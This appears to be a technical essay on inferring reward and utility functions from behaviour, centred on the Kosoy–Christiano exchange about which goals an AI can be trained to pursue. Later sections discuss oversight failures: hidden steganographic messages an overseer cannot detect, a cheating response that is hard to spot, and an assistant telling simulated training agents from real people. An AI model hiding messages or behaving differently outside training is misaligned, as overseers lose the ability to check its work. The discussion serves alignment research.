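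In the dog example, the observed action beats the alternative by (b + c)/2 − a in the garden and by (3c − b)/2 − d in the kitchen. These margins sum to 2c − a − d. If all rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the sum is largest when c = 1 and a = d = −1, whatever the value of b. So this rule does not recover the sparse true reward.

The observer can encourage sparsity by subtracting λ(|a| + |b| + |c| + |d|) from the sum. If λ is below 1, a and d remain at −1. If λ is above 2, every reward becomes 0. Only a λ between 1 and 2 gives the true reward, with c = 1 and the others at 0. Each calculation is a linear program, so adding the penalty takes little computation, but the observer has to guess a suitable λ. Without a required margin, directly minimising the number of nonzero entries would return the zero reward. With one, it becomes a sparse optimisation problem of a kind that is hard in general.

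Shehab and colleagues found a kind of sparsity that they can impose exactly. They consider rewards that change over time but stay constant for long periods, as when an animal explores, becomes thirsty and heads for water, then goes home. Among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, the observer looks for the one that changes the fewest times.

They assume a particular kind of noisy agent, called a maximum-entropy agent, which takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Its choice frequencies therefore show how much better one action is than another, which an optimal agent's choices do not. If πₜ(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s at time t, every fitting reward has the form

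rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)],

where ν can be any function of time and state, apart from being 0 at the end. The penalties that were free for an optimal agent are now fixed, and only shaping remains.

The algorithm works backwards:

1. Find the longest final stretch of time that a single constant reward can explain. Each candidate length requires solving a system of linear equations, and bisection keeps the number of candidates small.
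2. Fix the values at the start of that stretch, and find the longest stretch before it that a constant reward can explain.
3. Repeat until the stretches reach the first time step.

This greedy procedure finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time, because the choice of values in one stretch cannot shorten the stretch before it. Shaping can adjust any constant reward for the earlier stretch to match the later values, and applying the same potential at every step keeps that reward constant. (The published proof adjusts only the last reward of the stretch, which would itself introduce a change, but shaping the whole stretch repairs the argument.)

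The algorithm needs a great deal of data. Shehab and colleagues tested it on a five-by-five grid with 50 time steps and five changes of reward. It recovered all five changes from the exact policy or from eight million recorded trajectories, but only about one on average from 200,000. When data are scarce, the constraints are looser, so a simpler reward can satisfy them.

Shehab and colleagues also require the reward at each time to be a combination of a few unknown features, such as being at home or at the water. Finding the smallest number of features means minimising the rank of a matrix, for which no efficient general method is known. They instead minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a convex problem that standard methods can solve efficiently, but the solution may use more features than necessary. In their test with two true features, the method recovered both. When they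 added barriers to the grid, the policy computed from the inferred reward predicted optimal behaviour almost as well as the policy computed from the true one.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

An assistant that has no reason to prefer simple rewards could average over all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. A policy's expected sum of rewards is linear in the rewards, so the total utility function is the average of the candidates, as with linear utilities for divisible goods. If the assistant learns nothing more about the agent while acting, its objective is therefore an ordinary reward function on the same states. If the states are also few enough to list, inference preserves tractable maximisation in both senses.

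Averaging does not preserve sparsity. The average of a reward for being in the kitchen and a reward for being in the garden is nonzero in both rooms.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, work out the average of the candidate rewards, which depends on how the candidates are weighted. They show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen anything. They therefore limit the size of V and D instead of the size of the reward, which gives every policy the same weight.

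For an optimal agent, up to a constant and a change of scale, the average in each state the agent visits is then 1 for the action it takes and 0 for every other action. This follows from the formula of Zhao and colleagues. V is as likely to be positive as negative, so the shaping terms average to zero. That leaves only the penalties on the actions the agent avoids, which all have the same average.

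Inferring this reward takes almost no computation and relatively little data. To recover it exactly with probability 1 − δ, the observer needs about ln(n/δ)/p trajectories, where n is the number of states the agent visits and p is the probability of visiting the rarest of them in one trajectory. With n = 100, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 760 trajectories. Each trajectory must have at least as many steps as the environment has states.

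The average reward takes little computation because it contains little information. It is the trivial fit again. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a grid where the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. They then reversed the controls, so that the action for "right" moved the agent left. The policy computed from the average reward mostly repeated the expert's actions and so moved left. If the expert had wanted to reach the place where it stopped, this would be a failure. Without an assumption about rewards, such as that they depend on places and not on actions, the average cannot separate the expert's goal from its movements.

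### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

A more cautious assistant could choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that fits the observed behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli note that this is generally computationally hard, because finding the least favourable reward means maximising a convex function.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) found an easier case in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In this case, the observer wants to know only how much the agent prefers one given policy to another. For any particular reward, this is the difference between the two policies' expected sums of reward, which is linear in the reward. The observer can therefore use convex optimisation to find the smallest and largest differences over the set of rewards that fit the behaviour. The midpoint of these two values minimises the largest possible error,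 which is then half the distance between them.

In their example, a simulated person has preferences over three objects on a road, and the observer has six pieces of evidence, including a demonstration and several comparisons. Rewards that fit this evidence give a difference between the two policies of anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.2, which could be off by up to 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. An observer who picked an arbitrary reward that fit the evidence could have been off by up to 1.64.

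Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, does this with a polynomial number of samples and steps, provided some reward satisfies every constraint by some margin. No reward leaves a margin if a demonstration has to be exactly optimal, because an agent can equal the best possible total but never exceed it. The guarantee therefore applies only if the observer allows each demonstrator to fall slightly short of the optimum.

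When the observer wants a whole reward function and not just one comparison, the safest choice may lie outside the set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour. The agent's behaviour would then not be optimal under the chosen reward. Choosing the safest reward also does not ensure that it is sparse or otherwise simple.

### Attitudes to risk

A reward function in a Markov decision process cannot represent an attitude to risk over the total reward, because the agent maximises only its expected value. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of someone who has won either €0 or €100 and now chooses between €50 for certain and an even chance of €200. A cautious person might take the €50 if they had nothing so far and gamble if they already had €100. The choice depends on past winnings and the current state, so no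 reward for the current state and action alone can explain it.

They model the agent as maximising the expected value of U(total reward), where U is an increasing function. They assume that the observer already knows the reward, which may be an amount of money, and only has to infer U. This removes the freedom to shape the reward, but U is still not unique. In one of their examples, the possible totals of two actions have these probabilities:

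| Action | Total of 1 | Total of 1.5 | Total of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The agent takes the first action. If U(2) is fixed at 2, this shows only that U(1.5) ≤ (2 + 2U(1))/3. This rules out an agent that is indifferent to risk, which would take the second action because its average total is 1.4, compared with 1.35 for the first.

Planning for such an agent becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the state includes the running total and the agent receives the reward U(total) at the end. The values of U that fit the observed policy again satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so an observer who knows the policy can find a fitting U by linear programming, in time polynomial in the number of states and the number of possible totals. Lazzati and Metelli also give two provably efficient algorithms for an observer with limited data.

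The number of possible totals can become unmanageable. If the agent can take or leave a reward that starts at 1 and doubles at each step, there are about a billion possible totals after 30 steps. Rounding rewards to a coarse grid keeps the number manageable but loses some accuracy. An average of increasing functions U is also increasing, so when the reward is known, the total utility function stays in this class and is no harder to maximise than the agent's own.

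## Utility functions an agent can be trained to pursue

In a small environment, an observer who has inferred a reward function can calculate the best policy for it. In a large environment, engineers usually train an agent instead, which tries something, gets a score and adjusts its behaviour. A utility function that nobody can maximise exactly may still be useful if trainers can supply the scores. Kosoy and Christiano's 2016 exchange was largely about which utility functions let trainers do this.

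The exchange was in the comments on a post by Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, about act-based and goal-directed systems. An act-based system tries to take the action its user would currently want, while a goal-directed one tries to bring about some long-term outcome. In a post on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of AI safety research, Christiano called act-based approaches the most promising direction for work on AI control. He saw giving a system a long-term goal as a fallback in case no approach with more direct feedback worked. But he and Kosoy had each proposed a way to define such a goal.

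### Inference or simulated deliberation

Kosoy proposed starting from a description of a human being as a program A. The AI would look for the utility function U that makes it most reasonable, in a precise mathematical sense, to describe A as an intelligent agent pursuing U.

In Christiano's 2012 proposal, the simulated deliberation described earlier, the simulated person ends by writing down a function V that gives each of the AI's possible actions a number between 0 and 1. The proposal doesn't infer anything from behaviour, and nobody has to decide in advance what kinds of outcome a utility function should cover.

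Both proposals need a formal description of a human. Engineers could write one by hand, which would take a lot of neuroscience, or the AI could build one from observations. Kosoy saw little difference between the proposals in this respect. Her objection to Christiano's proposal was about computation.

To the AI, the simulation is an arbitrary program that eventually outputs a string of bits but takes far too much computation to run, so the AI would have to guess the output. If there were a good general method for guessing the results of exponentially long computations, the computation needed would grow only as a power of log T, where T is the number of steps the simulation takes. For T = 10³⁰, log T is about 100, so even its cube is only a million. Kosoy thought such a method unlikely to exist. The AI could also exploit some known structure in the simulation, but she saw none in Christiano's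 construction.

Any function can have a good estimator if the right information is built into it, so she didn't claim that an agent with such a goal is impossible. But for a sufficiently complex function, finding that information takes as much computation as computing the function itself, so the obstacle is the builder's limited resources. She also warned that being in a good complexity class isn't enough. An algorithm that takes n² steps plus an enormous constant still runs in polynomial time, but an agent built on it might improve without limit in theory and still take impractically long to become useful.

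Christiano agreed that no known technique could implement a goal defined this abstractly. He gave a simpler explanation, that some utility functions are easier to optimise because trainers can compute them and give the agent feedback.

### Estimating what is too hard to compute

Kosoy's objection drew on her theory of how well an agent with limited computing time can guess. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduce it with a bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers you 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. You can't test this in your head, but you know that about 6% of numbers of that size are prime. You also notice that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to a little under a quarter. You take the bet. (You lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

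The number plate contains all the information needed to answer the question, so in standard probability theory the probability was 0 all along. "A little under a quarter" was still a sensible estimate for someone with your arithmetic ability. You can't tell from one number whether an estimate is good, so Kosoy and Appel judge estimators on families of questions.

They define a problem as a bounded function u, which assigns a real number to each binary string x, together with a family of probability distributions D_K over those strings. K is a list of whole numbers that sets, for example, how long the strings are. An estimator P is an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in K, with limits on how many random bits and how much advice it uses. Advice is an extra string supplied with the algorithm, which may depend on K but not on x.

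P is an optimal estimator if its outputs are bounded and, for every algorithm Q within the same limits, some function ε from an agreed class of small errors satisfies

E[(P(x) − u(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − u(x))²] + ε(K)

for all K. The averages are over x drawn from D_K and over the algorithms' random bits. The formula uses squared error because the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the expected value. If u is always 0 or 1, that is the probability that u is 1. An optimal estimator may still be very inaccurate, as long as no efficient rival is noticeably better.

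Whether optimal estimators exist depends on which errors count as small. For their two existence theorems, Kosoy and Appel split K into J, which determines the distribution of inputs, and k, which determines the computing time. An error ε(J, k) counts as small if there are a constant M and a polynomial p such that, for every J,

Σ ε(J, k)/(k log k) ≤ M log log p(J),

where the sum runs over all k from 2 upwards. The sum of 1/(k log k) alone is infinite, so ε can't stay above any fixed positive level. But it can fall very slowly. An error of 1/log k qualifies, and halving it means squaring the computing time.

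One of the theorems is that every problem has an optimal estimator if the limits on advice and random bits are both steadily growing. A steadily growing limit is at most polynomial, never falls as k rises, and at least doubles when k is replaced by some polynomial in J and k. An efficient algorithm with advice must also be able to compute the limit on random bits. A limit proportional to log k is enough.

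To prove the theorem, let the advice be the program within the length limit that has the lowest mean squared error when run for k steps. The estimator runs that program. This works even if u is uncomputable, but then the advice may be uncomputable too. The theorem therefore guarantees that a good estimator exists for the result of Christiano's simulation, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, says that practical estimators without advice are known to exist only in very special cases.

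Some problems have no optimal estimator if advice is ruled out. One example is a problem whose answer is a single bit that depends on K but not on x, so that one bit of advice is enough to store it. Kosoy and Appel prove that if an estimator is optimal among algorithms without advice, algorithms with a fixed number of bits of advice can't noticeably beat it either, because there are only finitely many such advice strings and fixing any one of them gives an algorithm without advice. An optimal estimator for this problem would therefore have to be right almost all the time, which is impossible if no efficient algorithm can compute the bit for each K.

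### Problems that come with their answers

The other theorem needs no advice for a large class of problems, which Kosoy and Appel call samplable and Kosoy called generatable in the exchange. They compare these problems to an exam in which the examiner knows the answers but the candidate can't easily find them, although both have limited computing power.

A problem is generatable if an efficient program can output random pairs (x, t) such that the distribution of x matches D_K up to a small error, and the average of t for a given x, E[t | x], matches u(x) up to an error that is small on average over x.

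By the theorem, every generatable problem has an estimator that is optimal among efficient algorithms with logarithmic advice. This estimator uses only the advice the sampling program uses, so it needs none if the sampling program uses none. The theorem holds under two technical conditions. First, the sampling errors must still count as small when each is replaced by the largest error at that k or any higher k. Second, the limit on random bits must be polynomial, computable in polynomial time and never decreasing in k, and it must grow by a factor of at least log(k + 4) when k is replaced by some polynomial in J and k.

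When u lies between 0 and 1, the estimator works as follows:

1. Sample about 2(log k)² pairs (x, t).
2. Run every program of up to log k bits on each sampled x for k steps, and compute the mean squared difference between its outputs and the values t.
3. Choose the program with the smallest difference and run it on the real input.

The values of t may be very noisy, but this doesn't bias the choice. For any program q,

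E[(q(x) − t)²] = E[(q(x) − u(x))²] + E[(u(x) − t)²],

and the last term is the same for every q.

With k equal to a million, the estimator samples 722 pairs and tries about a million programs, which can take about 10¹⁵ steps. Each program is at most 19 bits long, less than three typed letters take up. Kosoy acknowledged that the search is grossly inefficient. Its purpose is to show that labelled examples are enough in principle. She described the generatable functions as roughly those that supervised learning can handle.

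A generatable function can still be infeasible to evaluate. Let f be a one-way function, which is easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can invert on more than a negligible share of inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate. A program picks y at random, computes f(y) and outputs the pair (f(y), y). If f never gives the same output for two different inputs, these pairs are examples of its inverse, the function that takes f(y) back to y. The program doesn't need to invert f because it starts with y. For example, it might pick the primes 1,009 and 2,003 and output their product, 2,021,027, along with the primes. If the primes had several hundred digits, no published method could feasibly recover them from the product on an ordinary computer.

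Kosoy and Appel give a version in which the answer is a single bit. The program picks a secret string s and a second string r of the same length. The input is the pair (f(s), r), and the answer is 1 if s and r both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. A theorem by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin implies that no efficient algorithm can predict this bit noticeably better than a coin toss. Always guessing ½ is therefore an optimal estimator, with a mean squared error of ¼. No feasible number of labelled examples would help a learner do better.

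### From predicting utility to maximising it

Kosoy at first suggested that a feasible utility function is one with an efficient optimal estimator, and she thought the utility function her method inferred had a good chance of being generatable. Christiano pointed out that although trainers could get a predictor to make an honest effort to predict U, this would not be enough to get a policy to make an honest effort to maximise it. The policy has to learn from the predictor's scores, which are useless if good and bad responses get the same score.

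For example, suppose a lottery wants its assistant to supply strings of 1,000 random bits. If one-way functions exist, a publicly known generator can stretch any 100-bit seed into 1,000 bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The lottery doesn't want strings that anyone could reproduce from a seed, so a string has utility 0 if some seed produces it and 1 otherwise.

This utility function is generatable. We can make a labelled example by first tossing a coin. If it lands heads, we stretch a random seed with the generator and label the result 0. If it lands tails, we toss the coin 1,000 more times and label the result 1, which is wrong with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. An efficient predictor can't tell the two kinds of string apart, so its best option is to score every string about ½. An assistant that learns from these scores has no incentive to toss coins rather than use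 the generator. Training therefore fails even though the predictor is optimal and the utility function is easy to maximise by tossing coins, which gives an expected utility of almost 1.

Kosoy conceded the point and proposed a stronger condition, which she called being sequentially generatable. It requires an efficient randomised program G that outputs a pair (x, p). Here x is a situation the agent might face, and p is a program for scoring responses to it. The utility of response y in situation x must be

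U(x, y) = E[ev(p; y) | x],

where ev(p; y) is the output of p when it runs on y. In terms of the exam, a generatable utility function provides a pile of answers that someone has already marked. A sequentially generatable one provides an examiner who sets a question and then marks whatever the candidate writes.

An agent can be trained to pursue U using samples from G. In each round, G draws x and p, the agent sees x and responds with y, and the trainer runs p on y to get a score. Because the agent chooses y without seeing p, the average score for each x and y is U(x, y), and a policy's average score over many rounds estimates its expected utility. If scores lie between 0 and 1, then by a standard bound about 3,500 rounds are enough to compare a million policies. With 95% probability, the policy with the best average score has an expected utility within 0.1 of the highest among them.

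The lottery's utility function does not meet this condition. If it did, anyone could take a string, run G repeatedly, score the string with each p and average the results, since the situation is always the same. This would be an efficient test for the generator's strings, and we assumed that no such test exists.

A sequentially generatable utility function can still be intractable for an agent to evaluate or maximise. Gilboa's gadget shopper has a utility function that is easy to evaluate, so p can compute it, and the function is sequentially generatable if an efficient program can sample prices and budgets. Maximising it is still NP-hard. In the Goldreich–Levin example, G can keep the secret s and give a response 1 point if it is the correct bit. This function is sequentially generatable, but an agent that sees only f(s) and r can't feasibly evaluate it, and no efficient agent can score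 noticeably more than ½ on average.

So training compares an agent with other efficient agents rather than with the best possible response. That standard seems reasonable for an assistant that has to be built with limited resources, but it doesn't guarantee good results.

Kosoy thought her own method of inferring utilities met the new condition, at least superficially, and argued that inference keeps a utility function within this class.

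### When prediction is enough

Kosoy later argued that a good predictor is enough after all if the agent's policy has to be deterministic. The predictor must be optimal for a distribution that gives noticeable weight to the responses of every short, fast program. The agent's policy, L, is then a version of Levin's universal search. It runs many short programs on x and gives whichever of their responses has the highest predicted utility.

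Suppose some other short, efficient policy M did much better than L, with an average utility of 0.9 against 0.5. The search also considers M's responses, so the predicted utility of L's responses must be at least as high as that of M's. The predictions are therefore too low for M's responses or too high for L's, by an average of at least 0.2 in one of the two cases. But another predictor could identify those responses by running M or L on x, and correct the error. It would be noticeably more accurate, which contradicts the assumption that the original predictor was optimal.

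The argument fails if M uses randomness, because the rival can't reproduce M's response to check whether y came from M. The lottery example is such a case. Kosoy thought that restricting the argument to deterministic policies mattered little. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the best deterministic policy is about as good on average as the best random one. She expected randomness to help significantly only in adversarial settings, and she considered Christiano's example to be one. She also thought the argument could cover random policies if the probability of each response is computable, because likely responses can then be told apart from unlikely ones.

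The lottery has a good deterministic policy too. A string of 1,000 zeros almost certainly has utility 1, because it is extremely unlikely that any seed produces it. If the predictor's examples include simple strings like this with correct labels, the search can find it. The string would be useless to the lottery, but that is a flaw in the utility function, not in the search.

Like the estimator for generatable problems, this search is far too slow to run. Kosoy hoped that practical learning algorithms would give satisfactory results in the same cases.

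### Goals that nobody can evaluate

Christiano doubted that a goal has to be in any such class. He argued that people can be motivated to pursue more or less any abstractly defined goal and stay competent while doing so. For example, someone who had resolved to do whatever an immensely long process of reflection would recommend could not run that process, but they could still defend their life and acquire resources as effectively as anyone else. He took this as evidence that an agent can pursue a goal it can't evaluate, even if no theorem guarantees that it does so optimally. If value inference had to rely on an algorithm generalising far beyond its training examples anyway, he thought it more promising to train an algorithm directly to maximise arbitrary goals written in symbols.

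Kosoy strongly suspected that this was infeasible, and thought people can optimise only very special goals of this kind. Her example was mathematical intuition, which people calibrate on formal proofs. A program can start from the axioms of a theory, apply random rules of inference for a limited time, and output a sentence it has proved or refuted, with a label recording which. Whether a sentence is provable is therefore a generatable problem for the sentences this program tends to produce, and the problem has an optimal estimator. But these sentences have short proofs or refutations. The estimator would do very poorly on arbitrary sentences, and Kosoy thought people would too.

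Christiano accepted most of this, including that there is almost certainly no optimal estimator for the result of an elaborate process of reflection, and that no obvious form of supervised learning would work. That was why he was pessimistic about abstract goals himself. But he thought a person could still do their best to maximise the result, and that this would be good enough for aligning an AI with human values. An agent has to be close to optimal only at shorter-term tasks such as gathering resources, where it can get feedback.

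Christiano's example is inconclusive because a person's skill at acquiring resources, which are useful for almost any goal, shows little about whether they can pursue this goal in particular. They have to start estimating what the reflection would recommend when they decide how to spend the resources, and Kosoy's argument applies to that estimate. Christiano could reply that they would then have far more resources for making the estimate. Whether that would help depends on how hard the reflection is to predict, which neither of them had a way to measure.

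Christiano agreed with Kosoy that a symbolic description of someone's preferences is no use as a training signal. But he objected that Kosoy's method had the same problem, because the utility function it inferred from a human might be just as infeasible to evaluate.

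## Whether inference keeps the utility function in the trainable class

An assistant that learns its goals by observing a person's behaviour pursues the total utility function, which is an average over the utility functions that might explain that behaviour. Computing this average directly requires doing the inference first, and Christiano doubted that anyone could evaluate the result. Kosoy replied that a trainer doesn't need to evaluate it, because a trainer who first picks a utility function and then generates the observations from it can score the assistant's answer without inferring anything.

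### The closure argument

Kosoy's argument assumes that every utility function V the trainer might pick is sequentially generatable, so each comes with an efficient program G_V that draws situations and programs for scoring responses to them. A round of training then has six steps:

1. The trainer draws a utility function V at random, along with its generator G_V.
2. The trainer builds a teacher, an agent whose utility function is V.
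3. The trainer runs the teacher and records observations o of its behaviour.
4. The trainer runs G_V to get a new situation x and a scoring program p.
5. The assistant sees o and x, but not V or p, and gives a response y.
6. The trainer runs p on y to get the score.

If each of the first four steps is efficient, together they form one efficient program that outputs a situation (o, x) and a scoring program p, as the definition of sequentially generatable requires. The scores also have the right average. For a given V, the average score of y is V(x, y), as long as G_V makes its random choices independently of the teacher's. The assistant doesn't know V, so for a given o and x the average is

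E[score | o, x] = E[V(x, y) | o, x] = U(o, x, y).

This is the total utility function, so U is sequentially generatable too. The situation x may itself be evidence about V if different utility functions tend to occur in different situations.

The trainer only has to generate the observations o from a utility function V, so it never has to work out which utility functions the observations support, which could be infeasible. The assistant does have to infer V from o, and may do this badly. *IRL is hard* describes a case in which, if public-key cryptography exists, no efficient learner gains anything useful from watching the teacher.

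Inference therefore keeps the utility function in the trainable class in the second sense defined earlier, which concerns the total utility function. The assistant never has to write down an inferred utility function.

Kosoy gave this argument in one paragraph of a comment, not as a published theorem. The paper by Kosoy and Appel from the same year proves results about estimating functions, not about agents that infer a utility function and pursue it. But the reasoning above is short enough to check, so the main uncertainty is about its assumptions.

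### A driver with a choice of roads

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of driver. One values the motorway at 1 and the coast road at 0, and the other values them the other way round. All drivers take the road they prefer on 80% of trips and the other by mistake on the rest. The assistant sees three trips and then plans a fourth, for which it can also choose a hill road that is worth 0.85 to both kinds.

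If the driver took the motorway twice and the coast road once, the assistant can compare how likely each kind of driver was to do this. For a given order of trips, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for a driver who prefers the motorway and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for one who prefers the coast. The probability that this driver prefers the motorway is therefore 0.128/0.160, or 0.8. The table gives the total utility of each response:

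| Observed trips | Motorway | Coast road | Hill road | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway 3 times | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.85 | Motorway |
| Motorway twice, coast once | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.85 | Hill road |
| Motorway once, coast twice | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | Hill road |
| Coast 3 times | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.85 | Coast road |

The trainer doesn't need any of these calculations. In each round, it tosses a coin to choose the kind of driver, simulates three trips, and looks up what the assistant's chosen road is worth to that driver. In 1,000 rounds, about 480 drivers will have used both roads. For those drivers, an assistant that picks the road they used more often will be right about 384 times and score 384, while one that picks the hill road will score 408. Training on these scores favours the hill road for mixed records, as the table does. Over all rounds, the best policy averages 0.92 per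 round, compared with 0.896 for always following the majority.

### What the trainer has to supply

The trainer needs a prior over utility functions that an efficient program can sample from. The assistant's conclusions depend on this prior. If the trainer assumed that only one driver in 50 prefers the coast, the best response to two coast trips and one motorway trip would be the motorway, with an expected utility of about 0.92. The motorway would also score best on average in training, because the training scores are based on the same prior.

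Taylor raised a similar worry about inferring values in general. We can test short-term predictions of someone's behaviour against what they do, but we get no feedback on whether a procedure has extracted the right values. Kosoy expected that any natural way of setting up the inference would lead to similar utility functions, but she had no proof.

The prior also has to fix a scale for each utility function. Multiplying all of a coast-loving driver's values by 20 would not change how that driver behaves. But it would make the hill road the best response even after three motorway trips, because the small chance that the driver loves the coast would count for much more. The trainer also needs a single polynomial limit on running time that holds for every generator. If each generator were efficient but had its own limit, a program that samples from all of them might not be efficient.

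Building the teacher may be the hardest step. If P ≠ NP, for example, no efficient teacher can always find the best bundle for Gilboa's gadget shopper. The trainer can build a teacher that matches some efficient method, but the real person might do better or fail in other ways. More generally, building a teacher for any given V requires knowing how to make an agent that pursues a given goal.

In principle the trainer can do this with the scores from G_V, but every round for the assistant would include the entire training of a teacher. If training a teacher takes a million steps and the assistant needs a million rounds, the total is a trillion steps. The total is still polynomial if both numbers are, but it could easily be impractical. The teachers also have to make the kinds of mistakes that people make, so the trainer needs a model of those mistakes.

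### Would a larger class survive?

Kosoy thought there might be feasible utility functions that are not sequentially generatable. If so, she hoped that her inference procedure, or some variant of it, would preserve this larger class. She didn't give an argument for this, and inference doesn't preserve every reasonable class.

Suppose an assistant is buying furniture for either Ann, who ignores the cost, or Ben, who cares only about the $10 limit, but it doesn't know which. Its total utility function is the sum of theirs, each weighted by the probability that the assistant is buying for that person. Each function is easy to maximise on its own, but if Ben is likely enough, maximising the sum is the knapsack problem, as it was for their committee.

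So inference can start from utility functions that are easy to maximise exactly and produce one that isn't. The one in this example is still trainable, because a trainer can pick Ann or Ben at random and score the purchase by that person's utility function.

### Preferences that nobody can check

Christiano agreed that Kosoy's setup nearly had the property that training requires, because the trainer ends up with a complete description of V. He worried mainly that the trainer might still have no efficient way to evaluate the assistant's possible actions.

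He gave the example of someone who is very unhappy if an output contains a hidden message. This preference is easy to describe, but good steganography makes a message look like random text. The preference is therefore not sequentially generatable in general, for the same reason as the lottery's utility function.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* contrasts steganography with Sudoku. An agent that solves a Sudoku can easily justify its answer, and trainers can reward it for that. With steganography, there may be a short proof that an output is bad, such as a key that reveals the message, but no short proof that it is good. The trainer therefore can't rely on asking the assistant to show that its output contains no hidden message.

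Christiano wasn't fully satisfied with his example because hiding a message takes more work than producing random text. He wanted a case where the bad response is the easier one. Kosoy suggested an example based on networks whose labels determine a single number. The assistant sees a network and must produce a different one that gives the same number. It could cheat by shuffling the original network's points, which is easy and might be hard to detect, whereas finding a different network is probably hard. Kosoy wasn't sure the example worked.

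She responded to the general concern by saying that it may not make sense to consider agents with arbitrary utility functions. As a working hypothesis, she assumed that the relevant utility functions are sequentially generatable. By the closure argument, inference then keeps them in that class.

This hypothesis is easy to satisfy during training, because the trainer chooses which utility functions to sample. But if a real person's preferences are outside the class, the assistant will treat that person as one of the agents it trained on. For example, it might treat someone who objects to all hidden messages as someone who objects only to those that are eventually discovered. The assistant would then be pursuing a substitute for the person's utility function, even though the training had worked as intended.

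### Training cases as complex as people

Christiano also objected to the simulations in Kosoy's procedure. As he understood it, the trainer samples preferences and a world containing an agent that pursues them imperfectly, simulates observations of that world, and scores proposed actions by the sampled preferences. He thought the simulated worlds and agents would have to be as sophisticated as people acting in the real world for the assistant to learn about people this way. If they were simpler, the assistant would have to generalise far beyond its training.

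Kosoy first replied that this needn't involve a leap, because if the problem has an optimal estimator, her agent would infer values as well as anything can.

Christiano accepted this as a statement about the limit of ever larger problems and computing budgets. But he pointed out that the same kind of argument would support training an algorithm to pursue any goal written in symbols, which Kosoy considered infeasible. He thought one can conclude little about a real application from such arguments unless the training cases are as complex as the real case.

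A guarantee of this kind can be very loose. Kosoy and Appel prove that an estimator counts as perfect under their definition of a small error even if it needs quasi-polynomial time to become accurate. For an input of length n, that could mean 2 to the power (log₂ n)² steps. When n is 1,024, this is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ steps, so such an estimator could be useless on any realistic computer.

Christiano also strongly suspected that developers would build powerful AI systems, and need to align them, before they could run the simulations needed for Kosoy's training process. A simulation of a vaguely human-like intelligence would itself be a powerful AI system, and he saw no reason why the first powerful AI should be one that simulates people.

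Kosoy replied that the training agents need only be as complex as the people the assistant can imagine, not as detailed as a brain simulation. The simulated worlds need only be as complex as those imagined people's picture of the world. She argued that any agent that understands human values must already have fairly good models of people. She thought an agent without such models would probably be much less dangerous, since it couldn't manipulate anyone, but would still pose some risk.

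According to this reply, a trainer can use crude simulations to teach a weak assistant, but an assistant that understands people well needs simulations that match its understanding. Kosoy suggested that trainers could either supply an efficient emulation of a human brain or supply observations and let the AI build its own models. She acknowledged that detailed simulations might themselves be beings that can be harmed, but thought Christiano's simulated deliberation carried the same risk.

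Christiano was also concerned that a good assistant should use its knowledge of the world to interpret people, which it could not practise on agents sampled in isolation. Kosoy proposed sampling each agent together with an environment to which it is partly adapted. The assistant would see both during training, and people and the real world afterwards. This addresses the missing context, but it requires the trainer to simulate how agents adapt to their environments.

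### The Sudoku objection

Christiano thought Kosoy's requirement was too weak. He argued that the training carries over only if the assistant can't tell the simulated agents from people. Making them as detailed as the people the assistant can imagine isn't enough, because an assistant can recognise abilities that it doesn't have.

For example, an assistant that can't solve a Sudoku in a human-like way can still check a completed grid, so it can tell that people solve them. If the simulated people couldn't, it would know they weren't real. The same applies to anything that is easier to check than to do. Christiano concluded that an AI would need most human abilities to produce simulations that fool itself. He had similar concerns about imitation learning, in which trainers reward an AI for behaviour that passes for human.

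Kosoy answered that a simulated person can have a cheat sheet. As in the earlier example of the two primes and their product, a simulator can pick the answer first, compute the question from it, and then show the question before the answer.

To simulate someone solving a Sudoku, the trainer can likewise fill in a complete grid and then erase some digits. The assistant sees only the puzzle, while the simulated person copies the missing digits from the complete grid. For the gadget shopper, the trainer can choose a bundle first and then invent products and prices that make it a solution.

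### Problems without a cheat sheet

Christiano accepted that some problems have this structure but saw no reason all of them should. His counterexample was random SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a randomly chosen list holds. If a trainer starts with a solution and builds the clauses around it, the list looks different from a random one that happens to have a solution.

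To see why, suppose each clause names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a stated value, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". There are eight ways to choose the three stated values. A trainer who has planted a solution must leave out the choice that contradicts the solution on all three variables. Each variable's stated value agrees with the solution in four of the remaining seven choices, so 4/7 of the stated values match the solution instead of half.

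With 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses, each variable appears about 12 times. For each variable, an observer can count the clauses satisfied by setting it to true, subtract the number satisfied by setting it to false, and square the result. The square averages about 12 in a random list and about 15 in a planted one, and 1,000 variables are enough to make the difference clear.

The trainer can remove this clue by also leaving out clauses that agree with the solution on all three variables. The values then appear equally often, but the assistant might find another clue, and any one is enough to tell the simulated people from real ones.

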